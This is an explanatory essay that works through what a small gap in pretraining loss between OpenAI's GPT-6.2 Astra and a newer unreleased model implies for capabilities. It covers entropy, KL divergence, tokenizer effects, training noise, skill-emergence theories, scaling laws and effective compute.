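# What a small difference in a language model's loss means for its capabilities

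## What does a language model's loss measure?

A language model is a program that predicts text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. At each point in a passage, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The model's loss measures how badly it predicts, and is higher when the model gave less probability to the tokens that actually came next. Developers track the loss throughout training and use it to compare a new model with an old one before testing either on tasks.

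OpenAI had tracked its models' loss privately since at least 2019, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). In November 2026 it published a series of the figures in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), an essay by its chief scientist, Pachocki. GPT-6.2 Astra, its strongest public model, has a loss of 0.761 nats per token on a set of OpenAI's own code. A newer, unreleased model has a loss of 0.732. The gap is 0.029 nats per token, just under 4% of Astra's loss.

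Pachocki wants developers to base shared safety standards partly on loss, so someone will have to decide whether a difference in the second decimal place is trivial or alarming. Few people have any feel for nats, the unit in which loss is measured here, and a difference that small looks like rounding error.

### Computing a loss

Developers build a model in two stages. In pretraining, the model is trained to predict the next token across an enormous body of text, which produces a base model. Post-training is everything the developer does to the base model afterwards. Much of it is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that earned a high score. Raschka (2026) argues in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* that pretraining supplies a model's knowledge and post-training gives it access to that knowledge. Kaplan (2026), a co-founder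 of the rival developer Anthropic, stresses in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, a reply to Pachocki, that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning. OpenAI's figures describe base models only, so the 0.761 describes the base model underneath GPT-6.2 Astra, not the finished product that customers use.

To see where such a number comes from, take Raschka's example sentence, "I really like chocolate", and pretend that each word is one token. Give the model "I" and look up the probability it assigned to "really". Then give it "I really" and look up "like", and give it "I really like" and look up "chocolate". Suppose the three probabilities are 0.05, 0.20 and 0.01 (invented numbers, but not silly ones). Their negative natural logarithms are 3.00, 1.61 and 4.61, and the average of those is 3.07. That average is the cross-entropy loss, which OpenAI's chart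 labels log-perplexity. In general, for a text of N tokens,

loss = −(1/N) × [ln q(token 1) + ln q(token 2) + … + ln q(token N)]

where q is the probability that the model gave to the token that came, in light of the tokens before it.

A token with probability 1 adds nothing to the sum, and the amount a token adds grows without limit as its probability approaches 0. Ivanov points out in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* that a model that never outputs the letter Z therefore has an infinite loss on ordinary text, yet could be arbitrarily capable.

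Perplexity is the exponential of the loss. For the chocolate sentence it is e^3.07, or 21.5, so the model was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing evenly among 21.5 tokens. Loss is measured in nats when it is calculated with natural logarithms and in bits when it is calculated with base-2 logarithms. One nat is about 1.44 bits, so the same sentence has a loss of 4.43 bits per token. The perplexity is the same in either unit, since 2^4.43 is also 21.5.

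For the two OpenAI models, the perplexity falls from 2.14 to 2.08. The loss falls from 1.098 to 1.056 bits per token, a gap of about 0.042. The reciprocal of the perplexity is the geometric mean of the probabilities given to the correct tokens, and it rises from 46.7% to 48.1%. Both models do far better than the imaginary model did in the chocolate example, mostly because program code is repetitive. Variable names recur, and an open bracket has to be closed.

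Bits have a concrete meaning here, because a good predictor is also a good compressor. Claude Shannon showed in the 1940s that anyone who can assign probabilities to the next symbol can store a text in about as many bits as its total loss, and Pachocki describes pretraining as the training of a compressor. With GPT-6.2 Astra's base model as the predictor, a million tokens of the test code would take up about 137 kilobytes. With the unreleased model they would take up about 132. (Neither figure includes the model itself, which is vastly bigger.)

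### Entropy and KL divergence

Part of a model's loss is unavoidable because text is not fully predictable. Suppose that after writing "I really like", people write "chocolate" half of the time, "music" a quarter of the time and "dogs" a quarter of the time. Two models predict the next word as follows.

| Next word | True probability | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| chocolate | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
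| music | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| dogs | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.30 |

Even a predictor that knew the true probabilities exactly would often see a word to which it had given only 0.25. Its average loss would be −(0.5 ln 0.5 + 0.25 ln 0.25 + 0.25 ln 0.25), or 1.040 nats. This quantity is the entropy of the text. Model B's loss is 1.060 and model A's is 1.263, and the amount by which each exceeds the entropy is its KL divergence from the truth (KL stands for Kullback and Leibler, two American mathematicians). For a true distribution p and a model q, the definition is

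D(p‖q) = sum over x of p(x) × ln[p(x)/q(x)]

D(p‖q) is the average log ratio of a sample's probability under p to its probability under q, with samples drawn from p. It is zero if the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. The order matters because D(p‖q) and D(q‖p) usually differ.

The link with loss takes one line of algebra. Because ln q(x) equals ln p(x) minus ln[p(x)/q(x)], the expected loss splits in two:

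−sum of p ln q = −sum of p ln p + sum of p ln(p/q)

loss = entropy of the text + D(truth‖model)

In the table, D(truth‖B) is 0.020 and D(truth‖A) is 0.223. In real text, the distribution changes from position to position depending on everything before it, but the same identity holds on average across positions.

Now subtract one model's loss from the other's. Both models face the same text, so the entropy cancels:

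loss gap = D(truth‖A) − D(truth‖B) = average of ln[B(x)/A(x)] over the real text

For the table this gives a loss gap of 0.203 nats. The KL divergence from B to A averages the same log ratio, ln[B(x)/A(x)], over text that B generates instead of over the test text. Here it is 0.105 nats, about half the loss gap, so the loss gap should not be read as the distance between the two models. The two quantities are guaranteed to be equal only if B generated the test text. In that case B is the true distribution, so D(truth‖B) is zero and the loss gap equals D(B‖A).

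The loss gap between two models can also be smaller than the divergence between them. Suppose one model assigns 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to the three words and another assigns 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3. Their losses are identical, but the divergence between them is 0.041 nats, more than the 0.029 loss gap in OpenAI's case. OpenAI's test text is its own codebase, not a sample of the unreleased model's output, so the 0.029 measures how much closer the newer model has come to that code. The difference in how the two models write could be larger or smaller.

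### The floor that nobody can see

The entropy is also called the irreducible loss, because no predictor can get below it on text it has not seen. The rest of the loss is the excess loss, D(truth‖model) in the identity above. A better model can reduce only the excess loss, so it would be useful to express a loss gap as a share of it, but that requires knowing the entropy.

The floor is easy to calculate for the chocolate table because the table gives the true probabilities. Nobody knows these probabilities for real text. Finding them would require counting how often each token follows each possible context, but a context of a few thousand tokens has usually occurred only once. The floor also depends on what the predictor can see. For example, a line of code is easier to predict when the rest of the repository is visible.

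A model's measured loss puts an upper limit on the entropy of the text. If the unreleased model reaches 0.732 on OpenAI's test code, the entropy of that code cannot be much above 0.732, but it could be anywhere below. If the entropy were 0.65, the excess loss (the loss above the entropy) would have fallen from 0.111 to 0.082, so the newer model would have removed about 26% of it. If the entropy were 0.30, the same step would have removed about 6%. Researchers estimate the entropy by fitting a curve to the losses of many models and extending it, but the estimate depends on the shape of the curve they choose and applies only to the text they used.

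### When two loss figures can be compared

A model's loss depends on the text it is measured on. The same model will have one loss on novels and another on tax law, so subtracting one model's loss from another's makes sense only if both were measured on the same text. OpenAI's series meets that condition because it covers 13 base models measured on one fixed set of code from the company's own codebase, according to *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), published by the AI evaluation group METR. Anthropic measures its models on its own codebase, so nobody can compare its published figures with OpenAI's, as The Rupture Brief reports.

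The next difficulty is the tokenizer, the component that cuts text into tokens. Loss per token depends on how long the tokens are, since a longer token holds more text and is harder to guess. Lambert, in *Perplexity of a probability distribution*, notes that one can lower perplexity just by changing the size of the vocabulary. The remedy is to divide the total loss by something that the tokenizer cannot alter, normally the number of bytes in the raw text:

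bits per byte = (loss in nats per token × number of tokens) / (number of bytes × ln 2)

When two models use different tokenizers, the one with the lower loss per token can be the worse predictor. Suppose one model's tokenizer splits a 1,000-byte file into 250 tokens, and the model's loss is 0.80 nats per token. Another model's tokenizer splits the same file into 200 tokens, and that model's loss is 0.95 nats per token. The first model's total loss is 250 × 0.80 = 200 nats, or 0.289 bits per byte. The second model's is 200 × 0.95 = 190 nats, or 0.274 bits per byte, so the second model predicts the file better.

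A difference in tokenizers could by itself produce a gap of 0.029. If the unreleased model's tokenizer cut the test code into 4% more tokens than Astra's does, its loss per token would drop from 0.761 to about 0.732 with no improvement in prediction. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger thezvi (2026) relays a concern that OpenAI's chart may not correct for a change of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. That change came long before the two models compared here, and the problem does not affect them if they share a tokenizer.

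The entropy is a lower bound on the loss only for text that the model has not seen. A model that had memorised the test file word for word would have a loss near zero on it. This problem, called leakage, affects public test sets because models pretrain on much of the internet and so see the test material, or near copies of it, during training. Weights & Biases' *OpenAI opens up about Pre-training GPT-4.5* gives this as the reason OpenAI tested on its internal code repository, which it deliberately keeps out of the training data. Because the repository is private, outsiders cannot rerun the measurement.

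Ivanov makes a more open comparison, using 19 models with downloadable weights. It scores their base models with a loss that doesn't depend on the tokenizer, on text more recent than every model's knowledge cutoff, so none of them can have trained on it. It measures this loss on three mixtures of text (web pages, code and miscellaneous material), and the results correlate strongly. The agreement is sometimes weaker on individual datasets, which is a reason for some caution about any series based on a single codebase.

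### Noise between training runs

Two loss figures that pass all of these checks can still differ by chance. Before training, developers set the model's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) to random values and shuffle the training text. A number called the seed determines each of these random choices. Changing only the seed produces a slightly different loss.

*Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) measured how much the final loss varies between training runs that differ only in their randomness. It trained a model of 300 million parameters on 200 million tokens, five times for each kind of randomness. The standard deviation of the final loss was 0.0082 when both the starting values and the data order varied, 0.0076 when only the starting values did, and 0.0072 when only the order did. Either source alone therefore produces nearly as much spread as both together. When both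 vary, the standard deviation of the difference between two runs is √2 times larger, or about 0.012. A gap of 0.029 would be about two and a half times that, so it would probably, though not certainly, reflect more than randomness.

Other experiments also suggest that noise matters at the third decimal place. *Effective Learning Rate Governs Loss Dynamics in Language Model Pretraining* (2026) compares training runs of a 124-million-parameter model under different settings that, by its theory, should produce the same loss curve. With the seeds fixed, the curves stayed within 0.0018 to 0.0026 of each other on average, and changing only a seed moved them substantially more. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) tests a new training method on models with 3 billion parameters. The method lowered the loss on a test of verbatim recall by an average of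 0.033 with two seeds and raised it by 0.014 with the third. An effect about as big as OpenAI's gap therefore changed sign with the seed, although the noise should be larger on this test because it is much narrower than a general body of text.

Some training runs also fail. *PolyPythias* (2025) added 45 runs to an existing family of small models, with nine new seeds at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Training mostly followed the same course whatever the seed, but some runs were outliers.

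Loss is at least steadier than accuracy on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) describes models of 1.3 billion parameters trained with eight different seeds. Their benchmark accuracy mostly varied greatly from seed to seed, while their perplexity on Wikipedia text was relatively stable.

None of these models is close to the size of GPT-6.2 Astra. The noise may well shrink with scale, since large training runs average over far more text at each step, but direct evidence is scarce. *Signal and Noise* (2025) explains that measuring seed noise requires training the same model several times, which is too expensive for large models. It proposes instead measuring how much scores vary across the last several saved versions of the model from a single run. OpenAI could do this for both of its models at little cost. The result would give some error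 bar for the 0.029, though it would not capture everything that a new seed would change.

Seed noise matters when a loss gap is used to support claims about methods, such as "the new training recipe is better" or "progress is speeding up", because a lucky run can make a recipe look better than it is. Someone who asks only whether this unreleased model predicts code better than this older one can ignore it, because a model that got its low loss by luck still has that loss.

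### Noise from the choice of test text

The measured loss gap between two particular models has sampling error, because a different sample of test code would have given a somewhat different gap. Both models read the same tokens, so the standard error of the gap is the standard deviation of their token-by-token difference in loss, divided by the square root of the number of tokens. If that standard deviation were 0.5 nats (an assumed figure), about 1,200 independent tokens would put a gap of 0.029 nats two standard errors away from zero. With a million tokens, the standard error would shrink to 0.0005 nats.

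However, tokens in the same file are far from independent. If the newer model is better at predicting code that uses a particular library, its loss will tend to be lower on every line that uses it. It is safer to treat each file, or each whole project, as one observation. If the gap varied across 50 files with a standard deviation of 0.1, the standard error would be 0.014, and an average gap of 0.029 would be just above the usual threshold of two standard errors. According to thezvi, OpenAI acknowledges that its held-out set is small.

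Whether the noise from training runs or from the choice of test data is larger depends on the case. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) compares the two for benchmark scores after further training of an existing model, where repeating a run takes little compute. The study repeated an identical recipe with new seeds and found that the spread between runs was about twice the error bar people usually quote, which covers only the choice of test questions. That ratio may not hold for losses, but an error bar on a loss gap that reflects only the test text will be too narrow for any claim about how the models were trained.

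## Why can a very small change in average loss matter?

The gap of 0.029 nats between GPT-6.2 Astra and OpenAI's unreleased model, assuming it is not noise, is small partly because it is measured per token, and people use models on thousands of tokens at a time. It is also an average over all tokens, many of which hardly test a model, such as a closing bracket or the second half of a variable name. A large improvement on the few that do may therefore change the average only slightly.

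### Small gaps add up over a passage

Log probabilities add, so over 1,000 tokens a gap of 0.029 nats per token becomes 29 nats. The exponential of 29 is about 4 trillion, so if a 1,000-token stretch of OpenAI's code has the average gap, the newer model assigns it about 4 trillion times the probability that Astra does.

This ratio grows rapidly with the length of the passage, from 18 for 100 tokens to about 10^126 for 10,000. Both probabilities are tiny. Astra gives the 1,000-token passage a chance of about 1 in 10^330, and the newer model gives it about 1 in 10^318. Neither model would ever reproduce the passage by luck, but a programmer wouldn't need that exact passage, because many others would do the same job. On a single token, the newer model gives the right answer only about 3% more probability than Astra does.

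The ratio measures the strength of evidence. If one of the two models had written the passage, and each was equally likely beforehand to be the writer, the odds after seeing the text would be 4 trillion to one in favour of the newer model. But a trivial advantage can produce evidence that strong if it is consistent. Suppose a bent coin lands heads 62% of the time, and two forecasters differ only in that one knows this and the other believes the coin is fair. The better forecaster's loss is lower by 0.029 nats per toss, and after 1,000 tosses the likelihood ratio between them is again about 4 trillion.

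So the trillions don't measure how useful a model is. A small advantage per token can compound in a long task where one wrong step ruins the result, but whether it does depends on which tokens the model predicts better.

### Averages dilute rare abilities

Sort the tokens of a test text into groups, by whatever ability each one calls for. Then

loss gap = sum over groups of (share of tokens in the group) × (fall in loss on that group)

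An ability may matter on only one token in 10,000, such as naming the variable that causes a bug. An older model might give the right token a probability of 0.7%, a loss of 5 nats, while a newer model gives it 90%, a loss of 0.1. The newer model can do something that the older one almost never could, but this lowers the average loss by only 4.9/10,000, or about 0.0005 nats. That is about a seventeenth of the seed noise in the small models of *Pre-training under infinite compute*. It would take 59 gains of this size to lower the average loss by 0.029 nats.

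Tokens contribute very unequally to a model's average loss. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) recorded the loss on about 10 million individual tokens for the Pythia series of open models. Losses near zero were by far the most common but added little to the average. Most of the average came from tokens with losses of 5 to 10 bits, or roughly 3.5 to 7 nats. Improving on a token that the model already predicts well therefore barely changes the average. Raising the probability of the correct token from 99% to 99.99% lowers the loss on that token by only 0.01 nats, even though it removes 99% of the remaining error.

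### Where the gaps between real models lie

A gap in average loss can come mostly from a small share of tokens. Most language models use attention, a mechanism that lets them look back at any earlier token. Gated convolutions are an alternative that needs less computation. In *Zoology*, Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues (2023) trained models of both kinds on the same data and measured how much of the difference in loss came from tokens that a model can predict by recalling something from earlier in the text. For example, if a document has already mentioned "Tim Rice", a model can use that mention to predict "Rice" after a later "Tim". To find such tokens, the researchers picked out the second token of any pair that had occurred earlier in the document but was rare in the training data. These were 6.4% of tokens, and they accounted for 82% of the average gap between attention and gated convolutions.

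One pair of models in that study, each with about 360 million parameters, had a loss gap close to OpenAI's. The attention model had a perplexity of 9.44 and a model of the RWKV design had 9.79, a gap of about 0.036 nats. On the recall tokens, their perplexities were 1.98 and 3.82, so the attention model typically gave the right token a probability of 51% and RWKV gave it 26%. RWKV was slightly better on the other 93.6% of tokens, so the average gap was small despite the twofold difference on recall.

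The share varied, though, and was only about 40% for a model that used convolutions without gating. These designs also differ in the mechanism that recall depends on, whereas two successive OpenAI models may not.

A similar pattern appears in long documents. In *What is Wrong with Perplexity for Long-context Language Modeling?*, Fang, Wang and colleagues (2024) measured how much the log probability of each token rises when a model is given all the preceding text instead of only the last part. In a collection of government reports, fewer than 10% of tokens gained more than 2 nats. They then computed perplexity on these tokens alone, leaving out any that remained hard to predict even with the full text. Across a range of models, this measure correlated at −0.96 with scores on LongBench, a set of long-document tasks. Ordinary perplexity on the same reports did not correlate with those scores.

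*Don't Stop Long-Context Continual Pre-Training Too Early* (Qiao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) applied this measure to training. It selected tokens that a reference model predicted well when given the full text, but more than 2 nats worse when given only a local stretch of 4,000 tokens. If such tokens made up 1% of a text and the loss on them fell by a full nat, the average loss would fall by only 0.01 nats, about a third of OpenAI's gap. As the models trained on more long documents, the loss on these tokens fell along a predictable curve, and scores on long-document and agentic tasks improved as it fell.

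Which tokens to isolate depends on the ability being measured. *Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2026) used the long-document measure to compare reasoning strategies on short texts. The measure's rank correlations were 0.60 and 0.62, compared with 0.82 for ordinary perplexity.

Gains can also be uneven across tokens when two models share an architecture. In *Small Initialization Matters for Large Language Models*, Hang, Yao and colleagues (2026) trained pairs of models that differed in the size of their random starting values, then compared them on 4 billion tokens. Predictions changed little or got slightly worse for most tokens but improved a lot for a minority. The improvement was largest on fairly difficult tokens, while the hardest were mostly noise, such as rare symbols, that neither model could predict. The effects reported for models with 1.5 billion parameters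 add up to a loss gap of roughly 0.08 nats. The score on GSM8K, a test of school maths problems, rose from 2.7% to 7.6%, and the average over eight benchmarks rose by 2.5 points.

Arora et al. and Hang et al. each compared models that differed in a known way, so we can't safely assume that an unexplained loss gap is also concentrated in a few important places.

### Two theories of skills beneath a smooth curve

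As models grow, their average loss falls smoothly. Two theories from 2023 try to explain how separate skills could underlie this decline, and they differ on what a small drop in loss would mean.

Michaud and colleagues assume that prediction breaks down into a large number of indivisible skills or pieces of knowledge, which they call quanta. A model either has a quantum or lacks it. They further assume that models learn the most useful quanta first, and that the frequency with which text calls on the quanta follows a power law, with the k-th most common needed on a share of tokens proportional to k^−(α+1). In the simplest version each token depends on one quantum, and learning that quantum lowers the loss on its tokens from b to a. A model that has learned the first n quanta then has a loss of

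L(n) = a + (b − a) × (share of tokens that need a quantum beyond the n-th) ≈ a + constant × n^−α

A model learns each quantum suddenly, but its average loss falls as a smooth power law because each new quantum affects so few tokens. The study demonstrated this on an artificial problem made of 500 subtasks, each of which was to determine whether the sum of three particular bits in a string was odd or even. Small networks learned each subtask abruptly, and roughly in order of frequency, while the average loss declined smoothly.

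If the theory is right, a modest change in loss can correspond to a great many skills. The exponent α was about 0.083 for the Pythia models. With that value, a model that has learned twice as many quanta has only 5.6% less excess loss. For OpenAI's gap, the formula gives 2.2 times as many quanta if the entropy of the test code is 0.30 nats, and about 38 times as many if it is 0.65. These multiples are unreliable because the exponent comes from small models on different text. The extra quanta would also come up less often than the earlier ones.

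In *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, Sanjeev Arora and Goyal (2023) ask why a tenfold increase in training data changes a model's behaviour so much when it changes the loss only slightly. They answer that most of the loss is entropy, which has nothing to do with the model's mistakes. In a well-known formula for how loss depends on scale, the entropy term is 1.61 nats, and going from 100 billion to 1 trillion training tokens cuts the term for limited data from 0.34 to 0.18. This reduction is a small part of the total loss but nearly half of what was left to gain from more data.

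A classic sentence illustrates the link between excess loss and understanding: "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." When asked who feared violence, a human reader is certain it was the councilmen. A model that splits its probability evenly between the two groups has a loss of ln 2, or 0.69 nats, and all of it is excess loss.

The theory assumes that each piece of text requires a few randomly chosen skills, and that suitable multiple-choice questions can test whether a model has understood the piece. It also assumes that the model's average loss on these questions closely tracks its excess loss on ordinary text. Because the skills are mixed at random, a model that makes errors on a small fraction of texts can have high error rates on only a small fraction of skills. It could still fail completely at one skill if all of its errors fell on texts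 that need that skill.

The same reasoning applies to combinations of skills. If we join texts in pairs, each joined text requires twice as many skills and is about twice as likely to contain a mistake. If the model's excess loss halves, the joined texts contain mistakes about as often as single texts did before. The guarantee that held for single skills then holds for pairs, and after another halving it holds for groups of four. With 10,000 basic skills there are about 400 trillion groups of four, so a model that handles a reasonable fraction of them must have learned many that it never saw in training.

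This theory's guarantees depend on the fraction of the excess loss that has been removed. A drop of 0.029 would halve Astra's excess loss only if the entropy of the test code were about 0.703. If the entropy were 0.30, the drop would remove about 6% of the excess, and the theory would guarantee very little. The theory also can't predict which subjects improve. Arora and Goyal note that models with equal loss can differ somewhat on language tasks.

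### What later work found

Michaud and colleagues acknowledged weaknesses in their theory. In the Pythia models, the loss on some tokens dropped sharply at one model size, but on most tokens it improved at several sizes. They suggested that predicting most tokens depends on many quanta, but said a smooth underlying process might be the simpler explanation. They had only one training run per size, so some of the sharp drops could have been noise.

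The closest test since then supports part of the theory. In *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tracked the loss on individual tokens in ordinary text across more than 110 training runs, with models of up to 6 billion parameters. The loss on a typical token stayed on a high plateau, dropped over a short interval and settled on a lower one. The drop came at a similar point when they repeated the run with a new seed, so noise is an unlikely explanation. They could reconstruct the slope of the overall loss curve from the distribution of these "learning times" alone. When they gave more weight to samples that the model was ready to learn, the loss fell 11% faster.

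This is good evidence that a smooth average can hide many separate steps, but weaker evidence for quanta. The study fitted an S-shaped curve to each token's loss, which picks out the largest drop and understates the others. A step on one token also may not reflect a new skill.

Models also seem to learn things in a more structured order than frequency alone would produce. In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) tracked 91 simple tasks through the training of open models with 410 million to 13 billion parameters. Some tasks combined others, such as turning a verb into its "-ing" form and then putting it in capitals. Different models reached a fixed accuracy on the tasks in a similar order, with an average rank correlation of 0.81, and mostly learned combined tasks after their parts. This fits Arora and Goyal's view that models learn combinations later than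 single skills, but it does not test their claim about how much excess loss must fall. The similarity between models disappeared when the study defined success relative to each model's own best score.

In *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026) revised the quantization theory to allow for such dependencies. In their version, a model tends to learn a skill sooner if many examples need it and the model's existing skills make it easier to learn. They trained a network on 64 toy tasks, and the fall in the average loss was 22.6 times as wide as the typical fall on a single task.

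According to *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025), the original theory predicts well how fast loss falls with model size but usually underestimates how fast it falls with training steps. No one has tested either theory on models anywhere near the size of Astra.

### The same drop without a new ability

A difference of 0.029 in average loss could reflect dozens of new abilities or none. Each row of this table describes a hypothetical change that would produce that difference.

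| What the newer model predicts better | Share of tokens | Probability of the right token, before and after | Fall in average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything, very slightly | 100% | 46.7% → 48.1% | 0.029 |
| The company's formatting habits | 5% | 55% → 98% | 0.029 |
| Names from recent software libraries | 1% | 5% → 91% | 0.029 |
| 59 rare abilities | 0.59% | 0.7% → 90% | 0.029 |

Code is full of arbitrary conventions about spacing, quotation marks and the wording of comments. A model that picks up a project's conventions faster will predict that project's code better without writing programs that work any better. Post-training may also override these habits.

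Memorised facts could have the same effect. OpenAI's private test code presumably relies on public libraries. A newer model has probably read more about their latest versions, so it would predict their function names better. That knowledge is useful to a programmer, but it isn't better reasoning, and the documentation could supply it. There seems to be no published measurement of how much of the loss gap between two strong models comes from style or memorised facts.

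Even a large fall in loss can leave a task unsolved. *How Data Shapes RoPE Frequency Usage* (2026) tested a method for stretching the context of Llama-2-7B, an open model, on long arithmetic problems. At a context of 8,192 tokens, twice the length the model was built for, the method cut perplexity from over 100 to 4.39. This lowered the loss by more than 3 nats, over 100 times OpenAI's gap, but the paper cautions that lower perplexity did not necessarily mean successful reasoning over the long context. Without the method, the model had broken down completely at this length, so much of the fall probably came from restoring basic fluency.

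An average can also hide a decline. In *Zoology*, RWKV had a small advantage on 93.6% of tokens but was far worse at recall. If that advantage had been slightly larger, RWKV would have had the lower average loss despite its worse recall. OpenAI could check for both problems by comparing its two models token by token on the same code, but outsiders have only the averages.

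## How much computing power or time is a loss difference worth?

OpenAI's two averages don't show which tokens the newer model predicts better. We can still express the gap of 0.029 nats in more familiar terms, as the extra computing power GPT-6.2 Astra's pretraining would have needed to close it, or the time OpenAI's models usually take to improve by that much.

### Scaling laws

As developers put more computing power ("compute") into pretraining, the loss falls along a smooth curve, and a formula for such a curve is called a scaling law. The best known comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained over 400 models, with 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens, and fitted this formula to the final losses:

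L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is an estimate of the floor, which is the entropy of the text. The A term is the loss from the model's limited size, and the B term is the loss from its limited training.

Training takes roughly 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, so a developer with a fixed budget has to choose between a bigger model and more tokens. The split that gives the lowest loss makes both grow as powers of the compute C:

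N ∝ C^(β/(α+β)) and D ∝ C^(α/(α+β))

If we put these into the formula, the A and B terms shrink at the same rate and merge into one:

L(C) = E + K/C^γ, where γ = αβ/(α+β) and K is a constant

This is the loss under compute-optimal training. The exponent γ determines how fast extra compute reduces the excess loss.

The values that Hoffmann and colleagues first published for this formula were inaccurate. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered data for 240 of the training runs from the positions and colours of dots in one of the original charts, and refitted the formula. They found that the first fit described the data badly, partly because the fitting software had stopped too early and partly because Hoffmann and colleagues had rounded their results. The corrected exponents are 0.3478 for α and 0.3658 for β, which makes γ about 0.178. With that exponent, doubling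 the compute removes about 12% of the excess loss, and halving the excess loss takes about 49 times the compute.

### Running a scaling law backwards

Suppose that OpenAI trained both of its models with the same recipe and that only the compute differed. We can then write the formula once for each model, subtract E from both losses and divide. K cancels, leaving

C(new)/C(old) = [(L(old) − E)/(L(new) − E)]^(1/γ)

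If the floor for OpenAI's test code is 0.50, the excess loss fell from 0.261 to 0.232, a ratio of 1.125. Raising that ratio to the power of 1/0.178 gives 1.9, so matching the newer model's loss would take about 1.9 times Astra's pretraining compute. Other floors give very different answers. The last column uses the exponent from the original, faulty fit to check how much the exponent matters.

| Assumed floor | Excess loss, Astra → newer model | Share of excess removed | Compute multiple, γ = 0.178 | Compute multiple, γ = 0.155 |
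|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.761 → 0.732 | 4% | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| 0.30 | 0.461 → 0.432 | 6% | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| 0.50 | 0.261 → 0.232 | 11% | 1.9 | 2.1 |
| 0.65 | 0.111 → 0.082 | 26% | 5.5 | 7.1 |
| 0.70 | 0.061 → 0.032 | 48% | 37 | 64 |

The exponent used here comes from 2022 models on a general mixture of text, and OpenAI has not published one for its current models on its own code. An exponent of 0.10 would raise the multiple from 1.9 to 3.2. The multiple depends even more on the assumed floor. It roughly quadruples as the floor rises from 0.30 to 0.65, both of which are compatible with everything OpenAI has published, and it grows without limit as the floor approaches 0.732.

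Current estimates of the floor are too imprecise for this conversion. The two fits above come from the same experiments, yet they give floors of 1.69 and 1.82 nats, a difference more than four times the gap we are trying to convert. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) concluded that the original advice for splitting a compute budget, which is to increase model size and training tokens in equal proportion, holds up well. But that advice doesn't depend on knowing the floor.

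Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, show how loosely the data can constrain these curves. For each of four published sets of training runs, including the Chinchilla reconstruction, they looked for curves that fit at least as well as the one the standard method returns. When they extended the curves to 300 times the compute of the largest run, the compute implied for the same target loss differed by a factor of 14 to 146, depending on the dataset. Comparing two neighbouring models is much easier than extrapolating 300-fold, but it also requires extrapolation if the curve comes from small experiments and the two models are at the frontier.

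OpenAI can estimate this far better than outsiders can, because it can train a series of smaller models with its current recipe and measure their loss on this same code. Raschka would like the company to redraw its loss chart with training compute on the horizontal axis. That would help, but it would not give a clean scaling law, because the 13 models span four years of changing recipes.

### Effective compute

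A better balance between model size and training data can lower the loss without extra compute. Hoffmann and colleagues demonstrated this with Chinchilla, which they trained with the same compute budget as Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model. Chinchilla has a quarter of Gopher's 280 billion parameters and was trained on more than four times Gopher's 300 billion tokens. The corrected formula predicts losses of 2.000 for Gopher and 1.974 for Chinchilla, a gap of 0.026 nats, slightly smaller than OpenAI's. By the same formula, a well-balanced model could have reached Gopher's loss with about half the compute.

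Effective compute puts better recipes and bigger budgets on one scale. It is the amount of compute that an older training method would have needed to reach the same result, and some developers have used it in their safety policies to decide when a model needs new tests. The related term compute-equivalent gain refers to a single improvement. If a new method gets the same result from 10 units of compute as the old one gets from 30, its compute-equivalent gain is 3, and

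effective compute = compute-equivalent gain × actual compute

So the 1.9 in the table is a ratio of effective compute. OpenAI might have used 1.9 times as much compute on an unchanged training recipe, or the same amount on a recipe 1.9 times as efficient, or 1.5 times as much on one about 1.3 times as efficient. We can't tell from the loss figures which of these it did.

The "result" in the definition can also be a benchmark score. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, used compute-equivalent gain to compare improvements that developers make after pretraining, such as better prompts, access to tools and fine-tuning. They estimated how much more pretraining compute would have raised a benchmark score by the same amount. Most of the improvements they surveyed were worth more than a fivefold increase in pretraining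 compute, and some were worth more than a twentyfold increase. Many of these improvements would not change the base model's loss.

### How fast recipes improve

Researchers call the growth in compute-equivalent gain over time "algorithmic progress". *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated its rate from the losses in over 200 evaluations of models from 2012 to 2023. The compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. At that pace, a 1.9-fold gain would take seven or eight months with no increase in compute.

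More recent estimates use benchmarks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines about 40 benchmarks into a single capability scale for around 200 models, then separates gains due to better software from gains due to more training compute. It estimates that the training compute needed to reach a given capability fell by a factor of about six each year. This is much faster than the halving every eight months, which is a factor of 2.8 a year. Part of the difference could be real acceleration, but the two studies also measure different things, because post-training improves benchmark scores but isn't reflected in a base model's loss.

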